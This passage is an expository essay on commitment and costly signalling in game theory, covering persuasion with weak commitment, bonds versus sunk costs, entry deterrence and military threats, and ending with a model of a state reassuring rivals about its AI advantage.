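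The prosecutor's investigation passes this test. If he knows the defendant is guilty, he is already certain of a conviction. If he knows the defendant is innocent, he would like a better chance of conviction than 3/7. But only a prosecutor who knew the defendant was innocent could gain from switching to a different investigation, so the judge would infer innocence from the switch.

The result changes when the receiver has a third action. Suppose a seller's product is good with probability 1/6. The buyer orders nothing if his belief that it is good is below 1/3, two units if it is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and three units if it is 2/3 or higher. A seller who doesn't yet know the quality should choose a test that leaves the buyer's belief at 0 or 1/3 with equal probability. She then sells one unit on average.

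If the seller already knows that the product is good, she won't settle for selling two units, because she can choose a test that proves its quality and sell three. The best test that meets Skreta and Koessler's requirement passes every good product and a tenth of bad ones. A product that passes is good with probability 2/3, so the buyer orders three units, and average sales are 3/4 of a unit. Knowing the quality in advance reduces the seller's average sales by a quarter.

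### Unreliable institutions and hidden tests

The sender may also fail to keep to its rule. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a leader asks a central bank to report on the economy, but with some probability the bank publishes whatever the leader wants. A firm then decides how much to invest without knowing whether the report is genuine.

Suppose the prosecutor can likewise replace the result of his investigation with an incriminating one in 20% of cases. He can still win convictions in 60% of cases by making the genuine investigation stricter, so that it incriminates an innocent defendant with probability 2/7 instead of 3/7. The total probability that an innocent defendant faces an incriminating report is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/7 = 3/7, as before. But if he can replace more than 3/7 of results, no investigation is strict enough to compensate, and the judge acquits everyone.

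Hidden tests can weaken commitment even if all reported results are genuine. A drug company may register one trial, run others later, and publish only the favourable ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a sender that has used the best rule never wants to gather more information, but this assumes the sender would have to disclose whatever it found.

After a test that leaves the buyer's belief at 1/3, the seller could secretly run a conclusive test and show the result only if the product was good. She would then sell three units of a good product and, if the buyer suspected nothing, still sell two of a bad one. But if the buyer expects this, his belief falls below 1/3 when he sees no second result, and he orders nothing.

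In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) show when this temptation matters. In their model, the sender runs one public test and then privately learns how many more it can run. If the receiver knew that number, the sender could run that many meaningless tests and show all the results to prove it was hiding nothing. If the receiver is sufficiently uncertain about the number, no equilibrium gives the sender its full persuasion payoff.

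The proof compares sellers who can run different numbers of tests. If they were getting the full payoff on average, a seller with one more test than another could copy the other's behaviour, then make the extra test conclusive and gain at least a fixed amount. With enough possible numbers of tests, these gains would add up to more than any seller could earn. The prosecutor doesn't face this problem because he already gets a conviction after an incriminating result, and the judge is certain of innocence after the other result.

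*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion in a model where all the tests are private. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the receiver adopts it if he thinks it is at least 75% likely to be good. With full commitment, he would adopt it two thirds of the time.

Suppose instead that the sender can always run one test, and after each test has a 50% chance of being able to run another. She uses a test that every good product passes and a bad one passes with probability 0.2. She repeats it as often as she can and shows a single pass if she gets one. A bad product passes at least once with probability 1/3, so a product that shows a pass is good with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. The receiver adopts every product that shows a pass, which happens two thirds of the time, as under full commitment. If the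 sender could run only one test, a pass would make him about 83% confident that the product is good. The stricter test offsets her ability to choose which result to show.

The two papers differ mainly in what they let a receiver believe after unexpected evidence. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem allows any belief. In the three-action example, it gives the seller her full payoff only because the buyer would refuse to order more even if she unexpectedly showed him conclusive proof that the product was good. That refusal is hard to justify, since Arieli and Stewart assume that no one can fake a result. When they require beliefs to be consistent with the evidence, they need an extra condition, which is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' condition when the sender cares only about the receiver's action. The prosecutor meets this condition, but the seller doesn't.

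### Payments instead of a promise to disclose

A sender who can't commit to what she will say may still be able to commit to paying if her advice is bad. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies payments that depend on the receiver's action and the true state, which a court can verify later. The sender sets the payments before she learns the state, so her choice reveals nothing about it.

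Suppose a shopkeeper's product is sound with probability 0.3, and she gains 1 from a sale. A customer buys if he thinks the product is at least 50% likely to be sound. The shopkeeper can recommend whatever she likes, but she has agreed to pay a third party a penalty of more than 1 if she sells a defective product. Because the penalty exceeds her gain from a sale, she recommends only sound products and makes a sale 30% of the time.

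She can do better with a lottery. She publicly commits to a contract that includes the penalty with probability 4/7, and only she learns whether it does. She then recommends every sound product, and recommends defective ones only if there is no penalty. The customer hears a recommendation with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of the recommended products are sound, so he buys. This is the same outcome as the prosecutor's investigation, and the shopkeeper never pays the penalty. The customer must not learn which contract applies, because if he knew there was no penalty, he would expect her to recommend everything and would not buy. Geffner proves that such lotteries give the sender exactly the Bayesian persuasion payoff whenever the penalties go to a third party.

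If the receiver can also commit to payments, both players may end up worse off. Suppose two states are equally likely. In the first, action A gives each player 4 and action B gives them nothing. In the second, A gives the sender 4 and the receiver nothing, while B gives the sender nothing and the receiver 2. Without payments, the receiver always chooses A, and the players' expected payoffs total 6. Now suppose both players commit at the same time to pay a third party if the receiver chooses A in the second state. The sender would pay 5 and the receiver 12. The sender then recommends B in that state and the receiver follows, so the expected total falls to 5, although neither pays anything. In this equilibrium, both keep their penalties because the receiver would ignore the sender's advice if either of them changed the terms.

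If the sender commits first, the players' expected total is at least the best they could get from always taking the same action, which is 6 here. If the receiver commits first, there is always an equilibrium that achieves the highest possible total, but other equilibria can be worse than having no payments.

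## When does a costly first move change incentives and not beliefs?

The shopkeeper's penalty worked by changing what she would later want to recommend. Other costly moves don't affect later choices and can work only by revealing something about the person who makes them. A promise can illustrate both.

Suppose a principal asks an agent to cooperate on a project and promises to share the results. An agent who cooperates gains 1 if the principal keeps her promise and loses 1 if she breaks it. Trustworthy principals always keep their promises and get 4 when the agent cooperates. Opportunists also get 4 if they keep the promise, but they get 6 if they break it. If the agent refuses, both get 0. The agent thinks the principal is trustworthy with probability 0.3, so he expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from cooperating and refuses.

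### A sunk cost and a bond

Suppose the principal can first spend an amount c in public, perhaps on a lavish office. This is a sunk cost, which she bears whatever she does next, so an opportunist still prefers breaking the promise to keeping it. The spending can help only by showing that she is trustworthy, which requires that

- an opportunist would not copy it: 6 − c ≤ 0, so c ≥ 6;
- a trustworthy principal would pay it: 4 − c ≥ 0, so c ≤ 4.

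No amount meets both conditions. Partial revelation fails too. If the agent cooperated with probability r after seeing some level of spending, that spending would be worth up to 4r to a trustworthy principal and up to 6r to an opportunist. Every opportunist would therefore match any spending that a trustworthy principal found worthwhile. The agent's belief would stay at 0.3, so he refuses in every equilibrium.

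Suppose the principal instead deposits a bond of 3 with a third party, who returns the money if she keeps her promise and gives it to charity if she doesn't. An opportunist who breaks the promise ends up with 6 − 3 = 3, so she prefers to keep the promise and get 4. The agent expects to gain 1 and cooperates. Both types post the bond and neither forfeits it. Because both types post it, the agent learns nothing from it and still thinks there is only a 30% chance that the principal is trustworthy. The bond would work even if he knew she was an opportunist.

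A sunk cost can work if trustworthy principals value cooperation more. If it is worth 8 to them, the conditions become c ≥ 6 and c ≤ 8, so any sunk cost from 6 to 8 separates the types. This is single crossing again, with the difference in what the types gain and not in what they pay. The bond is still better for everyone:

| | Trustworthy principal nets | Opportunist nets | Agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
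| Sunk cost of 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Bond of 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Compulsion also affects the two devices differently. If a law made every principal post a bond of 3, the agent would still cooperate. If it made every principal spend 7 on an office, the agent would learn nothing from the office and would refuse.

A bond has to exceed 2, or the principal would still do better by breaking her promise, and someone has to hold the money and judge whether she kept her word. A bond can also act as a signal. Suppose an opportunist would get −1 instead of 4 from keeping the promise. She would then lose by posting a bond of more than 6, whether she kept the promise or broke it, so only trustworthy principals would post one.

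### Capacity and low prices

An established firm can keep a rival out of its market by changing incentives or by changing beliefs. Avinash Dixit modelled the first in 1980, with an incumbent that builds capacity before the rival decides whether to enter. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts modelled the second in 1982, with an incumbent that charges a low price.

Suppose the price is 12 minus the total number of units sold. Each unit requires a unit of capacity, which costs 3, and there are no other production costs. Entering the market costs the rival 4.5, and after entry the two firms choose their outputs simultaneously. If the incumbent has built no capacity in advance, each firm produces 3 units and the price is 6. The rival then earns 9, which is more than the cost of entry, so it enters.

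Now suppose the incumbent has already built 5 units of capacity and can't resell them. Using that capacity adds no further cost, so the incumbent will produce 5 units even if the rival enters. The rival would then do best to produce 2 units, but at the resulting price of 5 it would earn only 4, so it stays out. The incumbent sells its 5 units at a price of 7 and makes 20 after paying for the capacity.

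The rival already knew the incumbent's costs, so the capacity has not changed the rival's beliefs about the incumbent's type. The 15 the incumbent spent is sunk, but the capacity makes its later output cheaper. Burning 15 would not have deterred the rival. Nor would capacity that the incumbent could resell at full price, because each unit it used would again cost it the 3 it could have got by selling. Building more than 5 units would not make the threat stronger, since the incumbent would leave the rest idle after entry. Dixit used this point against earlier models, including one of Spence's, in which incumbents deterred rivals with capacity they would not have wanted to use.

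The incumbent can change its price, unlike its capacity, as soon as a rival arrives. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a low price deters entry by revealing that the incumbent has low costs. Suppose the incumbent's cost per unit is either 0 or 3, and the rival, whose cost is 3, learns which only after entering. The rival would earn 4 against a low-cost incumbent, the same as against one with the 5 units of capacity, and 9 against a high-cost incumbent, the same as against one without them. The rival wants to enter only if the incumbent's costs are high.

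Without any threat of entry, a low-cost incumbent would charge 6 and a high-cost one 7.50. But if a price of 6 were enough to keep the rival out, a high-cost incumbent would charge it too, giving up 2.25 now to save 11.25 later. A low-cost incumbent therefore has to charge about 4.15 to set itself apart. At that price, a high-cost incumbent would give up as much now as it would save later, while a low-cost one gives up 3.4 to avoid losing 11.

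The low price doesn't prevent any entry that would have happened if the rival had known the incumbent's costs. The rival still enters against high-cost incumbents and stays out against low-cost ones. Capacity, by contrast, keeps out a rival that would otherwise have entered. A low price can also do this, but only in a pooling equilibrium. If more than 90% of incumbents have low costs, both types can charge 6, and the rival stays out because it can't tell them apart.

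### Commitments that others may not see

Capacity deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. In 1995 Kyle Bagwell showed that even slight doubt about what the first mover has done can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

Suppose the agent knows that the principal is an opportunist. Arranging a bond of 3 costs her a fee of 0.1, and the agent checks whether she has posted one, with a 1% chance of error either way. If he were sure that she would post the bond, he would blame a failed check on error and cooperate anyway. She could then skip the bond, break the promise and get 6, so posting the bond for certain can't be an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomising, she posts no bond and he refuses, as if he could not check at all. Bagwell proved that, for a broad class of games in which any observation can follow any action, moving first gives a player no advantage over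 moving simultaneously in equilibria without randomising.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that players may randomise. The example has an equilibrium in which the principal posts the bond 99% of the time. The agent always cooperates if he sees the bond. If he doesn't see one, he thinks it equally likely that she skipped it and that his check failed, and he cooperates 64% of the time. The principal gets about 3.89 on average, almost as much as the 3.90 she would get if he could check perfectly. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that games of this kind generally have an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small, and gave a theory of equilibrium selection that favours it. A selection theory is needed because the example also has a third equilibrium, in which the principal posts the bond only 1% of the time.

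Giovanni Maggi gave a different reply in 1999, arguing that private information can restore the value of commitment. Suppose half of all principals cannot post a bond, and only the principal knows whether he can. An agent whose check finds no bond has good reason to believe it, since many principals don't have one. He therefore cooperates only if he sees a bond, and a principal who can post one does so without randomising. Bagwell's result depends on the agent being so sure of the principal's move that he ignores what he sees.

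### Burning money with nothing to hide

In 1992 Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel studied a cost that seems unable to affect how the game is played, because it doesn't change later incentives and the player who incurs it has no private information to reveal.

Suppose two firms must each choose technical standard A or B. If both choose A, firm 1 gets 3 and firm 2 gets 1. If both choose B, firm 1 gets 1 and firm 2 gets 3. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Before they choose, firm 1 may publicly burn 1.5.

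1. If firm 1 burned the money and then chose B, it would get at most −0.5. It can get at least 0 by not burning anything, so it would never do this.
2. If firm 2 sees firm 1 burn the money, it should therefore expect A, and choose A itself.
3. Firm 1 can then count on 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 if it burns the money. Keeping the money and choosing B would bring at most 1, so it would never do that either.
4. Firm 2 should therefore expect A even if firm 1 burns nothing. Both choose A, and firm 1 gets 3 for free.

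This is forward induction, the kind of reasoning behind the intuitive criterion, but here firm 2 infers firm 1's plans rather than its type. Ben-Porath and Dekel proved that, in a wide class of games, merely having the option to burn money gives a player her favourite equilibrium.

There are good reasons to doubt this argument. By step 4, firm 1 can get 3 without burning anything, so if it burned 1.5, firm 2 might well conclude that firm 1 was confused or had not followed the argument. Firm 2 would then have little reason to draw the conclusion in step 2, on which the rest of the argument depends. The result also depends on which firm can burn money. If only firm 2 could, the same four steps would lead to B, and in reality almost anyone can destroy some of their own money. And if players don't reason by forward induction, it is still an equilibrium for both firms to choose B whatever firm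 1 burns.

Burned money can also reveal a type, even though burning a given amount costs every type the same. In Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk example, the sender wants an action 1/20 higher than the number she knows. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* shows that if she can burn enough money, such a game has an equilibrium that reveals the number exactly. If losses equal the squared distance from the action each side wants, a sender whose number is t burns t/10, which exactly cancels her gain from exaggerating. Her average loss, including the burned money, is then 0.0525, compared with about 0.018 in the three-interval equilibrium, where she burns nothing.

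### Tying hands and sinking costs

Threats between states are harder to classify because the same public threat can work as a commitment or as a signal. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for a leader to make a threat credible. She can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, or tie her hands by creating audience costs, which she would suffer at home if she didn't follow through.

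*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in a model. In one of its numerical examples, a defender holds territory that is worth 3 to it if it is resolute and 0.8 if it is not. The defender would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting costs it 1.5. War is therefore worth 0.3 to a resolute defender, who will fight if attacked, and −1.02 to an irresolute one, who would give up the territory instead. War costs the challenger 0.4. The territory's value to the challenger, which only the challenger knows, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.5. If the challenger is sure that the defender will fight, it attacks only if that value is above 1, which happens a third of the time.

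If the defender sinks costs, the resolute type has to spend 0.53, because an irresolute type would gain that much by passing for resolute. If the defender ties its hands, the outcome depends on how large an audience cost it can create.

- With an audience cost above 1.02, even an irresolute defender would fight rather than back down. Both types make the threat, and the challenger learns nothing about resolve but expects a fight. The audience cost works like the bond of 3, but the third of challengers who attack regardless now end up at war with irresolute defenders too.
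- An audience cost of 0.6 is too small to make an irresolute defender fight, and also too small to stop it bluffing. If half of all defenders are resolute, two ninths of the irresolute ones make the threat and back down if attacked. Challengers allow for this and attack 57% of the defenders who make the threat.

The table assumes that half of all defenders are resolute.

| What the defender does | Chance of war | Defender's average payoff |
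|---|---|---|
| Sends no signal | 40% | 0.48 |
| Spends 0.53 if resolute | 17% | 0.78 |
| Makes a threat with an audience cost of 0.6 | 29% | 0.73 |
| Makes a threat with an audience cost above 1.02 | 33% | 1.15 |
| Follows a spending rule fixed in advance | 17% | 1.00 |

Tying hands gives the defender the highest payoff if the audience cost is large enough, but it leads to war twice as often as sinking costs does. Fearon had already found this trade-off. If the audience cost is small, tying hands gives the defender a lower payoff than sinking costs does and a greater risk of war.

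Tying hands can also reveal resolve. Suppose the challenger's value can be as high as 2.5, so that 60% of challengers attack even a defender who is sure to fight. An irresolute defender would now lose on average by committing to fight. An audience cost of 0.53 is also enough to stop it bluffing, because it would have to back down so often. Only resolute defenders make the threat, and nobody incurs the audience cost. Fearon's distinction clarifies the difference between commitment and signalling, as Martin (2010) says in *International Institutions*, but tying hands isn't always commitment. In this example, whether it is depends on how many challengers would attack anyway.

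The last row of the table uses commitment to an information rule, here a law passed in advance that requires the defender to spend 0.1 if it is resolute and nothing if it isn't. As with the worker who commits to a token amount of education, the amount can be tiny. If more than half of all defenders are resolute, expected spending is lower under the reverse rule, which makes only the irresolute ones spend the money. Sawada and colleagues suggest that a state could bind itself by law or by an automated system, and point to the US system of military alert levels, which links each threat level to costly, visible preparations. But the reverse rule would require a government to pay for an announcement that it will back down, and any government in that position would have a strong incentive to break the law. Sawada and colleagues leave imperfect commitment to later work.

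### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's sunk costs and tied-hands costs are two of four types. A sender can pay a cost now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on what she does next. The other two types are installment costs, which she will pay later in any case, and reducible costs, which she pays now but can offset by following through. Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory is a sunk cost, and running it for years is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost of threatening war, because they make a war less damaging. The deposit in the promise example is also a reducible cost. A fine payable after a broken promise would be a tied-hands cost, but it would change the principal's incentives in the same way as the deposit.

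Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that country X had threatened to go to war unless country Z left a disputed territory. They were also told that the threat involved one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | When X pays | Does it depend on what X does next? | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
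|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made a threat more credible only if it was reducible. Other small costs may have failed because people who saw X choose 2 when it could have chosen 10 took this as a lack of resolve. The evidence that installment costs add credibility is weak, since a threat with an installment cost of 10 was not significantly more credible than one with a cost of 0.

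The ratings at a cost of 0 are a reason for some caution. All four groups read about a threat that cost nothing, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone therefore changed ratings by up to 1.34, more than raising the cost from 0 to 10 did for any kind except reducible costs. Some of the steep rise for reducible costs may reflect their low rating at a cost of 0.

The participants also had nothing at stake. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people played signalling games for money. Senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, as theory predicts, but receivers backed down equally often with and without the signal. Professionals may respond more. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of Israel's parliament for *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* and found that both of Fearon's signals affected the members' judgments of resolve.

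It is less clear that states send such signals in their pure form. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the examples of sinking costs in the main literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. Even mobilisation, the standard example, is mixed. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state has to pay for it whatever happens, but it also raises the chance of winning a war. It resembles Dixit's capacity, whose cost is sunk but which makes a later fight more attractive. Slantchev finds that bluffing is then possible in equilibrium, unlike in models where the signal only sinks costs or only ties hands. The political scientist Noam Reich predicts that resolute states won't use either kind of cost, so rivals will take such efforts as a sign of hesitation.

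### Promising not to use an advantage

Sometimes a state wants to show that it is harmless. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, calls this reassurance and treats it as a different kind of interaction from coercion. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a case in which the United States is about to develop AI powerful enough to give it lasting dominance over its rivals. A rival that expects to be at the mercy of the United States might start a preventive war.

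In their model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and a restrained state gains nothing from exploiting its advantage. The leading state sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. Suppose each side would lose 2 from a war now. If there is no war, an aggressive state could gain 6 by exploiting its advantage, and the rival would then lose 10.

A sunk cost fails here for the same reason as in the promise example. A restrained state would accept a cost of at most 2 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would accept up to 8, because it would both avoid the war and exploit its advantage. An installment cost fails in the same way, because the state bears it whether or not it shows restraint.

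A cost that the state bears only if it exploits its advantage can remove the rival's reason to attack. If the cost is at least 6, neither type will exploit the advantage. This is a bond, so the rival never learns which type it is facing. Patell and Guest find that such a cost can also separate the types if an aggressive state would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. With a cost of at least 8, the aggressive state would then not send the signal.

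Sunk costs can have a larger effect in some other models of reassurance. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models wars that start because two peaceful groups misread each other. If a reassuring message costs too little, hostile groups copy it until it means little, and if it costs too much, nobody sends it. At intermediate costs, hostile groups copy it just often enough to leave the receiver undecided. The message still prevents some wars, although a failed attempt at reassurance that becomes public can make a conflict last longer.

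Patell and Guest's main practical problem is finding a large enough bond. A dominant state might no longer care about its reputation, and a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that has grown rich from AI. They suggest keeping AI chips in another country, where the US could use them remotely but would lose them if it broke its word. An aggressive US might try to seize the chips, so whoever held them would have to be ready to destroy them. Patell and Guest also discuss removing the option to break the promise, for example with weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A rival would then have to verify that these weapons worked as described and that there were no others.

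They also worry that a restrained government might give way to an aggressive one. In their formal version, the rival attacks if the chance of such a change exceeds the cost of war divided by the cost of being exploited, which here is 2/10, or 20%. But this calculation assumes that the new government would exploit its advantage. A bond of 6 already deters the aggressive type, so a change of government matters only if the new one would gain more than 6 from exploitation, or if the bond has lost some of its value by then.

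The same 20% threshold explains why Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. A rival that thinks the chance of exploitation is 30% would attack, but measures that lowered its estimate to 15% would prevent the war, even if they fell far short of a guarantee.

Some of these measures could also increase a rival's fears. Patell and Guest note, for instance, that if the US promised closer oversight of secret programmes for AI-derived weapons, the promise could suggest that such weapons were on the way. A brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise warns that governments can send costly signals about AI without meaning to.
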